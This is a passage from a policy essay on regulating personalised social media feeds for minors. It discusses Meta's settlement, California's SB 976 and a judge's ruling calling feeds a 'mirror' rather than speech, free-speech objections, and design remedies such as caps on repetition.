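Supporters of Meta's settlement have compared it to the 1998 deal in which tobacco companies agreed to pay states more than $200 billion. In *Meta's Multibillion-Dollar Settlement Left a Lot to Be Desired*, Shahid (2026) rejects the comparison, partly because Meta's algorithms keep changing and draw on data about each user. A list of today's app features may not cover what next year's ranking model learns to do, whereas a ban on cigarette billboards remains useful for as long as companies sell cigarettes.

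The settlement doesn't bind individuals or school districts, and thousands of claims remain, as the California Courts Newsroom's *Meta settlement leaves thousands of youth-harm cases unresolved* (2026) notes. According to Keller, Texas settled separately for $1 billion, while Florida was still fighting its case in November and accused the other states of accepting "peanuts". TikTok has settled with Alabama for $116.2 million, plus $183.8 million if enough other states also settle. Keller considers TikTok's promises about its product weaker than Meta's.

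### Whether a personalised feed is speech

California's law SB 976 addresses ranking more directly than the settlement does. It bars platforms from giving minors an "addictive feed", meaning one personalised from their past behaviour, without a parent's verifiable consent. The platform couldn't use what Maya had lingered on to rank her feed unless a parent agreed. The law also limits a minor's default feed to an hour a day, and by 2027 companies will have to assess whether each user is a minor.

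Meta, TikTok and YouTube asked a federal court to block these provisions. They relied on *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 case in which the Supreme Court treated a platform's moderation choices as expression that the First Amendment protects. Meta argued that a personalised feed is likewise an edited compilation of other people's speech.

On 5 August 2026, Judge Edward Davila declined to suspend the law while the case continues, because he thought the companies were unlikely to win. He wrote that a personalised feed is "merely a mirror that reflects back to users their own perceived interests", according to Stanciuc (2026) in *A California judge just called your feed a mirror, not free speech*. By his reasoning, a company makes a moral judgement when it bans self-harm videos but not when it recommends cat videos, because it has no opinion about cats and has only predicted that the user will watch.

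The mirror is an imperfect description of most feeds. In the weights that X published in August, a reply counts ten times as much as a like, and someone at X chose those numbers. Many platforms also lower posts they consider poor quality, which looks more like editing. The judge's distinction could therefore give more protection to companies that rank by their own values than to those that rank purely by predicted viewing. That might be sensible, but it could also tempt a company to add a token value judgement to its formula so that it could call the whole feed speech.

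Both sides seem to change their account of who makes the feed. Companies sued over harm stress that other people made the posts, but when a state regulates how they select posts, they call the selection their own speech. These positions can be legally consistent, because a publisher of other people's words can also have free-speech rights. The claim that the feed is the company's speech is harder to reconcile with the claim that Maya made it herself. California blames Meta for its design choices but treats a personalised feed as a reflection of its user. That is consistent if a company can make a design choice without expressing a message.

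A mirror can also be a harmful product. A magnifying shaving mirror left in a sunny window can set fire to the curtains. It expresses no message and the sunlight doesn't come from the manufacturer, but the manufacturer chose the curve of the glass and could have included a cover. A company similarly chooses how strongly its feed concentrates a user's interests, and Maya's feed also affects her interests through the feedback loop. Calling the feed a mirror therefore doesn't settle the question in the company's favour, though none of this proves that the feed harmed her.

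### The free-speech objection

Critics of design liability worry that it will lead companies to hide lawful posts. Suppose a platform has ten videos about depression, and one would harm Maya, but the company can't tell which. The others include a diary of someone's recovery and a song that would comfort her. If the company could be liable for showing the harmful video but faces no penalty for hiding the rest, its cheapest policy is to hide all ten, and Maya wouldn't know what she had missed.

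Keller argues that the First Amendment bars many of the laws states have proposed and many of the claims their attorneys general have made. She says settlements let governments achieve the same results by private agreement, while the users they affect, including children, have no real chance to object. She also sees harm to privacy and competition. To find its teenage users, for example, a platform has to estimate the age of its adult users too. A time limit applies whatever the subject, so a 17-year-old following news of a protest runs out of time just as quickly as one watching pranks.

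Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a child-safety group, told Jackson (2026), in *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids*, that the Meta settlement was imperfect but included protections her group had long sought, such as safe default settings and meaningful time limits. Haley Hinkle of Fairplay, another child-safety group, argued that by asking a court to approve the changes, Meta had in effect admitted that the law can regulate platform design. That argument is weak, because a company can agree to terms that a court could not impose.

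A better reply is that many design rules don't depend on what a post contains. A limit on autoplay applies equally to videos about cats and videos about depression, and it removes nothing, so Maya could still search for the song. But such rules may do little about her particular problem. A limit might cut her viewing from four hours a day to two, which would be better, but her feed would still be full of sad videos.

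A limit on repetition might help more. A platform could cap how much of a feed any one subject can fill based only on what the user watches, and let users lift the cap. Platforms already space out posts by the same author. Maya would still see some sad videos, and nobody would have to decide which of them were acceptable. A chess enthusiast would have to press a button to get a feed full of chess, which seems a minor inconvenience. The cap would still need testing on real teenagers.
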